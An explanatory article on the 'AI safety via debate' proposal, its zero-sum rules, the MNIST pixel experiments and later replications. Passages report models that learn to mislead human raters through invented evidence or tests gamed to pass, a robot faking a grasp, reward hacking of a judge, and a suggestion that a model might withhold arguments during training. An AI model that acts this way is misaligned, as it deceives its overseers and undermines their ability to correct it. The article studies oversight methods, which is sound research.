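# AI safety via debate: the zero-sum debate game, the MNIST experiments and the evidence on human judges

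## What is the debate game, and what is it meant to achieve?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI agents answer the same question and then argue about their answers in front of a judge, who may know much less about the subject than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. They hoped that agents would learn to answer honestly, because an honest answer would be the easiest to defend against an opponent looking for mistakes.

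Debate is a proposal in scalable oversight, the study of how to reward good behaviour in an AI system when the behaviour is too complex for people to judge efficiently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists debate in this field alongside a simpler idea, giving each human judge an AI assistant.

### Where human judgement fails

Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of one evaluator's time. The researchers also spent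 two hours writing their own scoring formula, which produced a much clumsier flip.

In the same project, a robot whose task was to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, but they could do so only because they had noticed the problem.

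People notice fewer errors on harder tasks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human ratings. People then judged the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, they had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors, since three minutes is short for a passage of several thousand words.

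*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including attempts to spot deceptive models and unsafe actions by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Sonnet. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the human groups were right only 36.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which models do badly, so the results are a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions, but an overseer would want help with the sort of question they tested.

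In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks lack clear criteria of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system. Collecting more human feedback does not solve this, because training for approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss.

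### From demonstrating to debating

Irving, Christiano and Amodei ranked tasks by how much help the human needs. For the easiest tasks, such as labeling pictures, a person can do the task and the model learns to imitate them. At the next level, the person can't do the task but can recognize when it is done well. Irving gave the example of gymnastics in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He said he is bad at it but can tell when somebody else does a graceful flip.

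Answers that look fine but contain a hidden flaw are harder still. A person would judge them correctly if someone pointed out the flaw, so one could train a second agent to do that. Irving illustrated this with an experiment in which employers received pairs of CVs that were identical apart from the name, and called back the applicants with white-sounding names more often. An agent could tell a reviewer to ignore the name and look at the education and experience. But the criticism may also be wrong in a way that the reviewer cannot see, and then someone has to point out the flaw in the criticism.

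Irving said that for a long time this looked to him like a ridiculous stack of epicycles, with one module to explain answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, changed his mind. If each module's job is to attack the output of the one before it, the stack reduces to a two-player game, and machine learning had just turned out to be very good at such games.

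### The rules

Let *Q* be the set of possible questions, *A* the possible answers and *S* the possible statements. The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question *q* from *Q*.
2. They state their answers, *a*₀ and *a*₁, which may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole debate (*q*, *a*, *s*) and decides which agent wins.
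5. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Nobody supplies the correct answer. If the question comes with more material than a person could read, the agents may reveal pieces of it as their statements, as long as they cannot forge them. In the first experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, each statement was a single pixel.

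Step 5 makes this a zero-sum game. If Alice wins with probability *p*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *p*, so the two cannot raise the total by cooperating. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea because there is no independent definition of honesty, so the agents could collude on lies that are consistent with each other.

The agents improve through self-play, in which one model argues both sides against copies of itself. This keeps the debaters evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies he could not refute, but a copy of Alice should be able to detect most of them. Self-play also provides opponents of suitable difficulty from the start, when both sides are weak. Training requires more games than humans could judge, so the original plan was to train another model to predict human verdicts and have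 it judge most of the games.

In a current version of the game, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Google model write solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and attack those solutions as Bob. A weaker model judged each debate by voting eight times. If six votes went to Alice, her reward *r* was 0.75 and Bob's was 1 − *r*, or 0.25. The judge was not updated while the debaters trained, and the debate rewards did not use the correct answers. Bob offered no answer of his own, only criticism, which simplifies step 2. The trained model exploited the judge's errors less than a model trained without an opponent.

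Once training is over, the game can stop after step 2, and a user can simply take the opening answer. Debaters that open with answers they cannot defend keep losing during training, so they learn to open with answers they can defend. In the interview, Irving called taking the opening answer the weakest way to use the system. A user could also have the model play a thousand debates on the same question to see which answer tends to win, or judge a debate personally to find out why an answer holds up.

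The opening answer can be long. Suppose a user asks for a book on ethics and the two agents, Alice and Bob, each write one. If Bob's book has a malicious argument in the middle of its 300 pages, Alice only has to point to that passage. If the system has to act in the world, each action would get its own debate.

### Alaska or Bali

The original paper explains the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. That answer is hard to assess by itself, since a better destination may exist. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Then Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

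By this point the judge has favoured Bob, then Alice, then Bob again, and may have felt quite sure each time. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. The stopping point therefore depends on what the debaters know rather than on how sure the judge feels, which is sensible because the judge knows less than they do.

Now suppose that Alice had changed her answer to Hawaii instead of bringing up the passport. Hawaii is warm and an American doesn't need a passport to go there, so it may well be the best of the three. Bob should still win, because Alice's original answer was Alaska and Bali was enough to beat it. This rule makes sense for training because the loss pushes the model towards opening with Hawaii next time, and the opening answer is the one people will use.

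The rule also keeps debates short. All the arguments that bear on the holiday form an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, including the nicer beaches in Bali and the pleasant summers in Alaska. A debate follows one path through that tree. If both agents are strong, each picks the reply that does the most damage, and the outcome of the single path is evidence about the whole. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's opening move is any good, but can watch two copies of the program play on to the end and count the score. (They also give the idea a mathematical form, by analogy with the theory of how hard problems are to compute.)

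For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would find the debate game's approach unnatural. If a debater makes one moving argument and another that turns out to be misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

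Some questions don't come down to a single disputed point, because the answer depends on weighing many pieces of evidence together. "AI safety via debate" (2018) suggested that one agent summarize the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. This works if the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, still think debate has no good answer to the problem of weighing correlated evidence.

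### The central claim

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than exposing an opponent's lie.

Irving gave an example from a debate about quantum computing before a judge who did not know the field. One side might falsely claim to know that quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The opponent asks for the algorithm. Replying that one probably exists sounds weak, so the liar has to invent one. The opponent can then question its details until the dispute comes down to a line of algebra that the judge can check. The lie fails if the opponent can show that any one of the liar's later statements is false.

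That asymmetry helps only if the judge recognises the refutation. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the most successful strategies must inform the judge well rather than confuse the judge or prolong the debate indefinitely. Debate can fail if the judge already believes the lie, or if the false argument is so tangled that neither debater can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the claim as empirical, and it could hold for some subjects and judges but not others.

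If it does hold, they hope for three more things. One is that in every equilibrium of the game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) put this more plainly in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, saying that no debater should earn more reward by answering dishonestly. They add that this has to be true of debaters with realistic computing power, since an equilibrium that no actual model could reach is of little use.

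Training must also be able to find such an equilibrium and stay there. Self-play had worked for Go and chess, but no theory explained why it should converge. Irving and colleagues describe one way it might not. If both agents become honest, they may forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and one could then return to lying and win for a while. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a model might also deliberately avoid certain winning arguments during training so that they aren't reinforced.

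The remaining hope is that an agent trained through debate will be about as strong as one trained with no safety measures. Developers have little reason to adopt a safe method that gives them weaker systems. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly. But Irving and colleagues suggest that looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think anyway.

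Even with all of these in place, Buhl and colleagues would expect debate training to limit the share of dishonest or mistaken outputs, but some would remain. They therefore confine their argument to settings where a few errors do little damage, and say nobody could yet make it convincingly.

### How experiments differ from the proposal

In the game as proposed, either debater may choose the true answer, and both may choose it. In most experiments, however, the researchers take a question whose answer they know and assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. This is almost unavoidable with human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. The reasoning is that if the honest debater beats every possible liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a model trained to play well would end up honest. A win over a clumsy liar is only weak evidence that the honest debater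 would also beat a skilled one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In their open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would have given on its own, and the other must argue against it. This is closer to training, where the danger is that a weak judge rewards a model's sincere mistakes.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person hears from one expert who may be misleading them. A single agent, the consultant, argues unopposed for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where a person has to decide whether to accept one model's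 answer. A judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) say consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat for this reason. A harder test is whether the judge does better after a debate than when answering alone.

Finally, the debaters must have some advantage over the judge, or there is nothing to oversee. In 2018 it was hard to find a task on which AI systems were better than people, so Irving and colleagues instead created an information gap by giving the debaters evidence that the judge did not see. Michael and colleagues created one by letting the debaters read a short story and showing the judge only the arguments and the excerpts that the debaters chose to quote. In a capability gap, everyone has the same material but the debaters reason better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives the example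 of debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge.

Debate that helps a judge who lacks information may not help one who lacks the ability to follow the reasoning. A judge who has not read the story under debate is close to guessing, so almost any genuine quotation will help. But seeing the facts again does nothing for a judge who has them all and cannot follow the reasoning, which is nearer to the position of people overseeing a system more capable than they are. This gap in ability is also harder to create in an experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with non-experts and weaker models as judges, and hid no text from anyone. It relied on general benchmark rankings to show that the debaters were stronger than the model judges, but those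 rankings may not reflect how large the advantage was on the ten scientific and technological topics under debate.

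## How did the MNIST experiment work, and what did it find?

Irving and colleagues ran one machine-learning experiment for their 2018 paper, and it used no language. Two programs were given a picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, each by revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could not access the rest of the picture. With six pixels revealed in total, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The same classifier identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels.

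The two percentages measure different things, and about half of the difference between them comes from a single rule of the game.

### Why handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, so the researchers looked for a test that did not require language. Using images also made it easy to give the debaters more information than the judge, since the debaters could see the whole image while the judge saw only a few pixels. Each of those pixels stands for one point that a debater might make in a conversation.

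The proposal lets agents reveal small parts of material too large for a person to take in, and the digit game takes this to an extreme, with one pixel per turn. The pixels have to be genuine, since two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Debaters can therefore choose which pixel to reveal but can't alter it, so a liar has to mislead the judge with true evidence.

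The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection for testing image-recognition methods. *THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), with values from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. Classifiers that receive the whole image do very well. On the database's own list, error rates on the test images range from 12% for the weakest method to 0.23% for the best, a committee of 35 neural networks.

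Every MNIST digit is scaled to fit the same box and centred in the grid. This helps the judge a great deal, because the position of even a single inked pixel is a clue. For example, ink near the top right is common in a 5 and rare in a 6.

### The judge

The judge was a sparse classifier, a neural network trained to identify a digit from a few visible pixels. Its input had two layers, each the size of the image. The first was a mask, with a 1 at every revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The second held the values of the revealed pixels, with zeros elsewhere.

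The mask adds no information in this game. Debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so any nonzero value in the second layer already marks a revealed pixel. The mask would matter if debaters could also reveal background pixels, because a zero could then mean either "blank" or "not revealed".

Irving and colleagues took the network's design from a tutorial for TensorFlow, a machine learning software library, and changed only the input. They trained one judge on six nonzero pixels per image and another on four, choosing new random pixels each time. The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or about 64 passes through the training images, and the four-pixel judge trained on 50,000 batches, or about 107 passes. When shown random pixels, the six-pixel judge was 59.4% accurate and the four-pixel judge was 48.2% accurate. Blind guessing would be about 10% accurate.

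From then on the judge was frozen. Irving and colleagues point out that training the judge together with the debaters would have been a particularly bad test, because it would require the right answers during the games, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

The debaters can also exploit a frozen judge by looking for unusual sets of six pixels that push it towards a particular answer. A digit with 150 inked pixels contains about 14.3 billion sets of six, and the judge trained on only a few dozen random sets for each image.

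### A game about a 5

In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a picture of a 5. Before any pixels are revealed, Alice, the liar, claims that it is a 6, and Bob claims that it is a 5. They then take turns revealing pixels, three each.

A 5 and a 6 both have a round curve at the bottom, so Alice reveals pixels along it. Her pixels are all real, and together they look like the lower half of a 6. Bob replies with pixels from the top right corner, where this 5 has ink and most 6s in MNIST have none.

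After the sixth pixel, the judge produces ten logits, one for each digit. A logit is the raw score a network gives to a class before converting scores into probabilities. Only the logits of the two claimed digits decide the winner. The logit for 5 is higher than the one for 6, so Bob wins.

The other eight logits don't affect the result, even when one of them is the highest. Suppose the judge's logits were 3.1 for 8, 2.4 for 5 and 1.9 for 6, with the rest lower. The judge's best guess would be 8, which is wrong, but Bob would still win because the 5 he claimed has a higher logit than the 6 Alice claimed.

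The researchers expected the honest debater to win, based on the intuition that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. If so, six pixels, half chosen by the honest debater and half by the liar, should be more informative than six random ones.

### Search in place of training

The debaters chose their pixels without any training, using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the ones that have gone well so far. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 rollouts. In each rollout, it picked pixels for both sides until it reached a leaf of the game tree, and the judge evaluated the result. The program then updated its record for each pixel along the path. After the last rollout, it revealed the pixel it had tried most often from the current position.

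The debaters could use search instead of training because the game is short and the program could consult the judge as often as it needed. A trained debater might lose even when it was arguing for the truth, because it had learned badly. Irving and colleagues describe their searching debaters as a model of the limit in which agents make no generalization error, since the search works directly on each test image. The experiment can therefore show whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but not whether self-play would teach a model to play that way, which the proposal also depends on.

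The paper also gives the rule for choosing pixels within a rollout. It is a variant of an algorithm called PUCT, which the researchers took from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. As printed, the program picks the pixel *a* that maximises the following quantity at position *s*:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* × *P* × √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried pixel *a* from this position. The sum under the square root, taken over every available pixel *b*, is the total number of tries from the position. The constant *c*, set to 1 here, controls how much the search explores. *P* is a prior estimate of how promising the move is, which in AlphaGo Zero comes from a trained neural network. Irving and colleagues had no such network, so they gave every pixel the same *P*, 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels in the image.

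The debate paper prints only the exploration half of the rule, *U*. This cannot be the whole rule, because *U* is largest for the pixels that the search has tried least and does not depend on whether a pixel led to a win. The original rule, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, maximises *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where *Q* is the average result of the rollouts that went through that move. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the same sum for AlphaZero, a related program that plays chess.

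A made-up position with 100 nonzero pixels, where *P* is 0.01, shows the difference. Suppose the search has made 400 tries from this position, so the square root of the number of tries is 20. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the average for an untried pixel as 0.

| Pixel | Tries so far | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.60 | 0.01 × 20 / 100 = 0.002 | 0.602 |
| B | 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 × 20 / 10 = 0.020 | 0.520 |
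| C | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 20 / 1 = 0.200 | 0.200 |

With *U* alone, the search would try pixel C next even though A has done well, but with *Q* + *U* it returns to A. It still tries C later, because *U* for an untried pixel grows as the total number of tries rises. If A keeps winning 60% of the time and no other pixel does better, the search tries C after about 3,600 tries, when *U* for C reaches 0.01 × 60 = 0.6.

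The missing term is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, and the best evidence for that is the results. A search guided by *U* alone would spread its 10,000 rollouts evenly, about 100 to each pixel, so both players would reveal pixels more or less at random. When the judge can pick any of the ten digits, the honest debater would then win about 59.4% of six-pixel games, whoever went first. The paper reports 67.4% when the honest debater goes first and 81.5% when the liar does, so the program must have been using the results of its rollouts.

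Even this small game has a large game tree. With 100 pixels to choose from, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95, or about 858 billion, possible sequences of six pixels and about 94 million of four. Graham (2013), in *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition*, puts the average MNIST digit at 150 nonzero pixels, which raises these counts to about 10.3 trillion and 486 million.

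The program uses 60,000 rollouts in a six-pixel game, so it explores only a tiny part of the tree. On the last turn, a digit of average size has 145 unrevealed pixels left, and 10,000 rollouts are plenty to check them all. On the first turn, the program judges each pixel from a small sample of the possible continuations. It therefore plays close to perfectly at the end of the game but only approximates optimal play at the beginning.

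### Nine lies for every image

Precommitment requires a debater to keep the answer it named at the start. Alice lost the holiday debate under this rule when she switched to Hawaii. In the digit game, the rule stops a lying debater from waiting to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble before choosing its answer.

The liar may still choose any lie at the start. To model that choice, Irving and colleagues played nine separate games for each image, one for every wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. Random mistakes in the search make this demanding standard even harder to meet. If the honest debater should win all nine games but loses 1% of games to search errors, it will lose almost 9% of the images.

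The researchers reduced this noise by playing three games with different random seeds for each lie and averaging the results. That makes 27 games for each image and turn order, or about 1.6 million rollouts with six pixels. Averaging raised the honest win rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four, so it accounts for little of the overall result.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a version without precommitment. The judge names the digit with the highest logit out of all ten, and the liar wins if it is any wrong digit. In the made-up example above, where the judge scores 8 above 5 and 6, Bob would lose.

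The game is much harder for the honest debater without precommitment. Bob has only three pixels to rule out every wrong digit at once. If he uses them to show that the picture isn't a 6, Alice can steer the judge towards an 8. With precommitment, he only needs to show that a 5 fits better than the one digit Alice has named, and he can choose different pixels in each of the nine games.

### Results

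The table gives the full results, averaged over the two turn orders in the rows marked "mean".

| Pixels revealed | Who moves first | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate without precommitment | Honest win rate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
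| 6 | liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In every row, the honest win rate is higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. The margin is narrowest in the first row, where the honest debater moves first with four pixels and no precommitment. There the honest win rate is 51.0% and the judge's accuracy is 48.2%. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in each percentage is only about half a point, so even this difference is probably real, though too small to be of much practical use.

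Precommitment helps the honest debater more when the judge sees fewer pixels, raising the mean honest win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 points with six. With precommitment, going from six pixels to four lowers the honest win rate by only 3.7 points, while the judge's accuracy on random pixels falls by 11.2 points. Irving and colleagues connect this with their argument that short debates can work when debaters must stick to their opening answers.

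Both versions favour the player who moves second. With precommitment, the honest debater gains about 3 points from going second. Without it, the gain is 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 with six.

The rules give some advantage to the player who moves second. The paper gives a short proof that, with perfect play, moving second is never worse than moving first. Suppose the honest debater can always win when moving first. When moving second, the honest debater can ignore the liar's latest pixel at each turn and reply as if it had not yet appeared. If the liar has already revealed the pixel that the plan calls for, the honest debater can reveal any other pixel and treat that one as the liar's move. By the end, the revealed pixels are the same as in a game that the honest debater had started and won. The judge's input doesn't record who revealed a pixel or when, so the honest debater wins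 again. The same argument applies to the liar.

The proof doesn't establish how large the advantage should be. Part of the measured difference may come from the search, since the second player also moves last, and the last move is the only one the program can check completely. Without precommitment, a liar who moves last can search all the remaining pixels for one that makes the judge choose any of the nine wrong digits. A liar who has named a single digit has far fewer ways to win, which would explain why precommitment shrinks the difference so much.

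In actual use nobody would know which debater was honest, so nobody could arrange for that one to go second. This is a reason to look at the mean, or at the lower of the two figures. Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to remove the imbalance in future debates. The debaters could make their statements at the same time, or play twice with the order reversed and have the judge compare the two debates. Or the weaker position could get a bonus, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. A bonus would be easy to add to the digit game, where the judge already produces numerical scores. The researchers say it is unclear how to ask human judges for such scores.

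### The lies that worked

On random pixels, the six-pixel judge's mistakes followed no obvious pattern. But in debates with precommitment, most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think this probably happens because the debaters can reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 does, plus some more that closes the two loops. An honest debater with a 5 could refute the claim that it is an 8 at once by showing that one of the gaps is blank, but the rules allow the debater to show only ink, and nearly all of the ink in a 5 is consistent with an 8. Likewise, a debater with an open-topped 4 can't show the gap that distinguishes it from a 9. The lie that the 5 was a 6 was easier to defeat because this 5 had ink at the top right, where most 6s have none.

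In some of the 11.1% of images that the liar won, the best evidence for the truth was in background pixels, which the rules did not let players reveal. Those wins don't show that a skilled liar can beat a skilled honest opponent in a fair exchange. It's hard to say how many there were, because the researchers did not run the game with background pixels allowed. That version would also be harder to search, since a player could start with any of 784 pixels and there would be about 22,000 times as many six-pixel sequences as the actual rules allow for a digit with 150 inked pixels.

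Debates in language don't have this restriction, because a debater can say that something is missing. In the cat and dog game that the same researchers built for human players, the debaters could talk, but they could also make false statements.

### What the percentages measure

The paper's summary describes debate as boosting the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but these figures measure different things. The 59.4% is the judge's accuracy when it has to choose among ten digits, while the 88.9% is the share of images on which the honest debater beat the best available lie, with the judge comparing two digits at a time.

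The results without precommitment allow a cleaner comparison. There the judge again chooses among all ten digits, exactly as it does on random pixels, and the only change is in how the pixels are selected. Accuracy rises from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. That is the effect of letting two opponents choose the evidence. The rest of the improvement comes from precommitment:

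| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, ten digits | Gain from debaters choosing the pixels | Further gain from precommitment | Honest win rate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | +11.5 points | +25.5 points | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | +15.0 points | +14.5 points | 88.9% |

With four pixels, more than two thirds of the improvement comes from the precommitment rule. That part should count as more than a scoring trick, because precommitment is part of the proposal and a real debate would have it too. But a matched baseline would apply the same rule to random pixels. The judge would compare the true digit with each of the nine lies in turn, using a fresh random set of pixels each time, and the baseline would be how often the truth won all nine comparisons. The paper doesn't report this figure.

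The 88.9% also isn't the accuracy of a trained system. A model trained to win should learn to name the right digit on images where the truth beats all nine lies, but it would have a reason to name a wrong one where some lie beats the truth. The honest debater wins on 87.4% of images when moving first, so it can win from both positions on at most 87.4%. The actual share may be lower, because it may lose some of those images when moving second.

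Both debaters chose their pixels by querying the judge's network thousands of times. The honest debater may therefore win with pixels that a person would also find informative, like the top right corner of the 5, or through a quirk in the network that happens to favour the true digit. The win rate includes both kinds of win without distinguishing them. Inputs that exploit such quirks are called adversarial examples, and the blog post says that debate does not try to solve the problem they pose. The results come from one network design trained on random pixels, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of judge and even weaker evidence about people.

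The 2018 experiment lacked the most important comparison, a consultancy condition in which a single player chooses all the pixels. Without it, the experiment can't isolate what the opponent adds. In a debate, half of the pixels come from a player that knows the right digit and can find out which pixels will convince the judge of it. Those pixels could raise accuracy above the level for random pixels even if the opponent contributed nothing useful.

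A single dishonest agent with six pixels and no opponent would probably have fooled this judge on many images, in which case the comparison would have favoured debate. This is a guess, because the researchers did not run that experiment. *my personal research agenda version 1* reports a later MNIST experiment that did include consultancy. It used a different form of debate, in which one agent proposes an answer and the other criticises it. Debate recovered about 95% of what the agenda calls gold accuracy, compared with about 90% for consultancy.

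## Does the MNIST result survive repetition and stronger comparisons?

The basic result of the digit game has held up. A 2019 replication found similar win rates. In August 2026 Emanuel Ruzak published a version in which both debaters play perfectly, and the first debater still named the right digit on about 95% of images. Ruzak also tested consultancy, in which a single agent has no opponent, a comparison the original experiment lacked. That agent named the right digit on 90.4% of images. Debate therefore did better, but its lead disappeared once the judge had trained on the kind of evidence that the agents choose.

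### The 2019 repetition

Vojtěch Kovařík, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal rebuilt the game at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams try out AI safety research. As in 2018, the debaters used Monte Carlo tree search to choose which nonzero pixels to reveal to a sparse classifier. The team tried games of 4, 6 and 10 pixels, and varied the number of rollouts per move from zero, which makes the moves random, to 100,000, ten times the original number.

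The honest win rates closely resembled the original ones and rose with the number of pixels. But strong search is slow, so the team used fewer images as the search got stronger: 10,000 for random play, 4,000 for 100 rollouts, 400 for 1,000 rollouts, and 100 for each of the two strongest settings. With 100 images, a win rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The win rate dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, which the team attributed to the small sample. The repetition makes a serious mistake in the original experiment unlikely, but it could not have detected a difference of a few points.

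The team's new finding was that the second player had a very large advantage when the search was weak, and that most of it faded as the search got stronger. They suspect that the second player benefits mainly because the search has fewer moves to look ahead, and not because that player can respond to the opponent's pixel. That would be less worrying than a flaw in the rules. However, the 2018 experiment, which used 10,000 images, found an advantage of 14 to 17 points without precommitment even at 10,000 rollouts. On 100 images, the gap between two win rates can easily be off by 10 points, so the question is still open.

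The honest debater did somewhat worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. Clothing fills more of the picture than a digit does, so the search has more moves to consider. Doubling the available pixels from 150 to 300 multiplies the number of six-pixel sequences by about 67. The lower win rates may therefore reflect weaker play, though the team did not test this separately.

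### A classifier that learns from debates

The 2018 debaters chose their moves by search and didn't learn from the games. The 2019 team built a small prototype to test whether a model could learn from debates. A neural network, which never sees the correct labels, looks at the whole image and proposes a digit. Two debaters that choose moves by search then play a six-pixel game over that proposal, without precommitment. The network trains towards the proposed digit if it wins and doesn't update if it loses.

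Training was stable, and the network's accuracy rose considerably above the honest win rate in the debates it had learned from. Kovařík and colleagues think some of the errors cancelled out. Suppose, for pictures of a 5, the proposal "5" wins 60% of its debates and each wrong digit wins 10%. The network often receives misleading rewards, but these are spread across the wrong digits, while the correct rewards all favor "5".

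The judge had learned from labelled digits, so the correct labels entered the process indirectly. The debaters also used only 100 rollouts per move, which the team expected to give about the same results as training on debates with random moves. The prototype therefore shows that a network can learn from a weak judge's unreliable verdicts, but not that skilled debating helped.

### Which answer would a good debater choose?

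Kovařík and colleagues also defined what a debate should achieve, because a win rate can be misleading. The true answer might beat 99.9% of the alternatives and still lose to one lie that wins even more often, so a debater who cares only about winning would choose that lie.

The value *v*(*a*, *b*) is the expected result for a debater who defends answer *a* against answer *b*, where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The values for all pairs of answers form a zero-sum game in which each debater's only move is to pick an answer. The debate is truth-promoting if this game has a single equilibrium, in which both debaters pick the true answer. For other cases, the team defined a truth-promotion likelihood, which is the chance that a debater picks the true answer in an equilibrium drawn at random from all the game's equilibria.

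Suppose a picture of a 5 has three possible answers, 5, 6 and 8, and 5 beats 6 but loses to 8, so the truth wins half of its debates. If 8 also beats 6, both debaters will always pick 8, and the likelihood is 0. If 6 beats 8 instead, the answers form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, so each debater picks each answer a third of the time, and the likelihood is 1/3. The truth has the same win rate in both cases, but a system trained to win would behave quite differently.

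The 2018 scoring rule would count both cases as wins for the liar, since at least one lie beats the truth. Measuring the likelihood on MNIST would take debates between all 45 pairs of digits in both turn orders, or 90 games per image instead of 18. The team left this for later work.

### A game small enough to solve

Ruzak shrank the game until a computer could solve it exactly. A grid divides each picture into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. That allows only 58,905 sets of cells, so the program can run the judge on every one. It then finds the best moves by minimax, in which each player picks the move with the best outcome for itself, assuming the opponent also plays its best.

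In a debate, player A names whichever digit gives it the best result when both sides play perfectly, and A always moves first. In a 2-turn debate, A reveals two cells and then the opponent, B, reveals two. In a 4-turn debate, they alternate, revealing one cell at a time. In consultancy, A names a digit and reveals all four cells itself.

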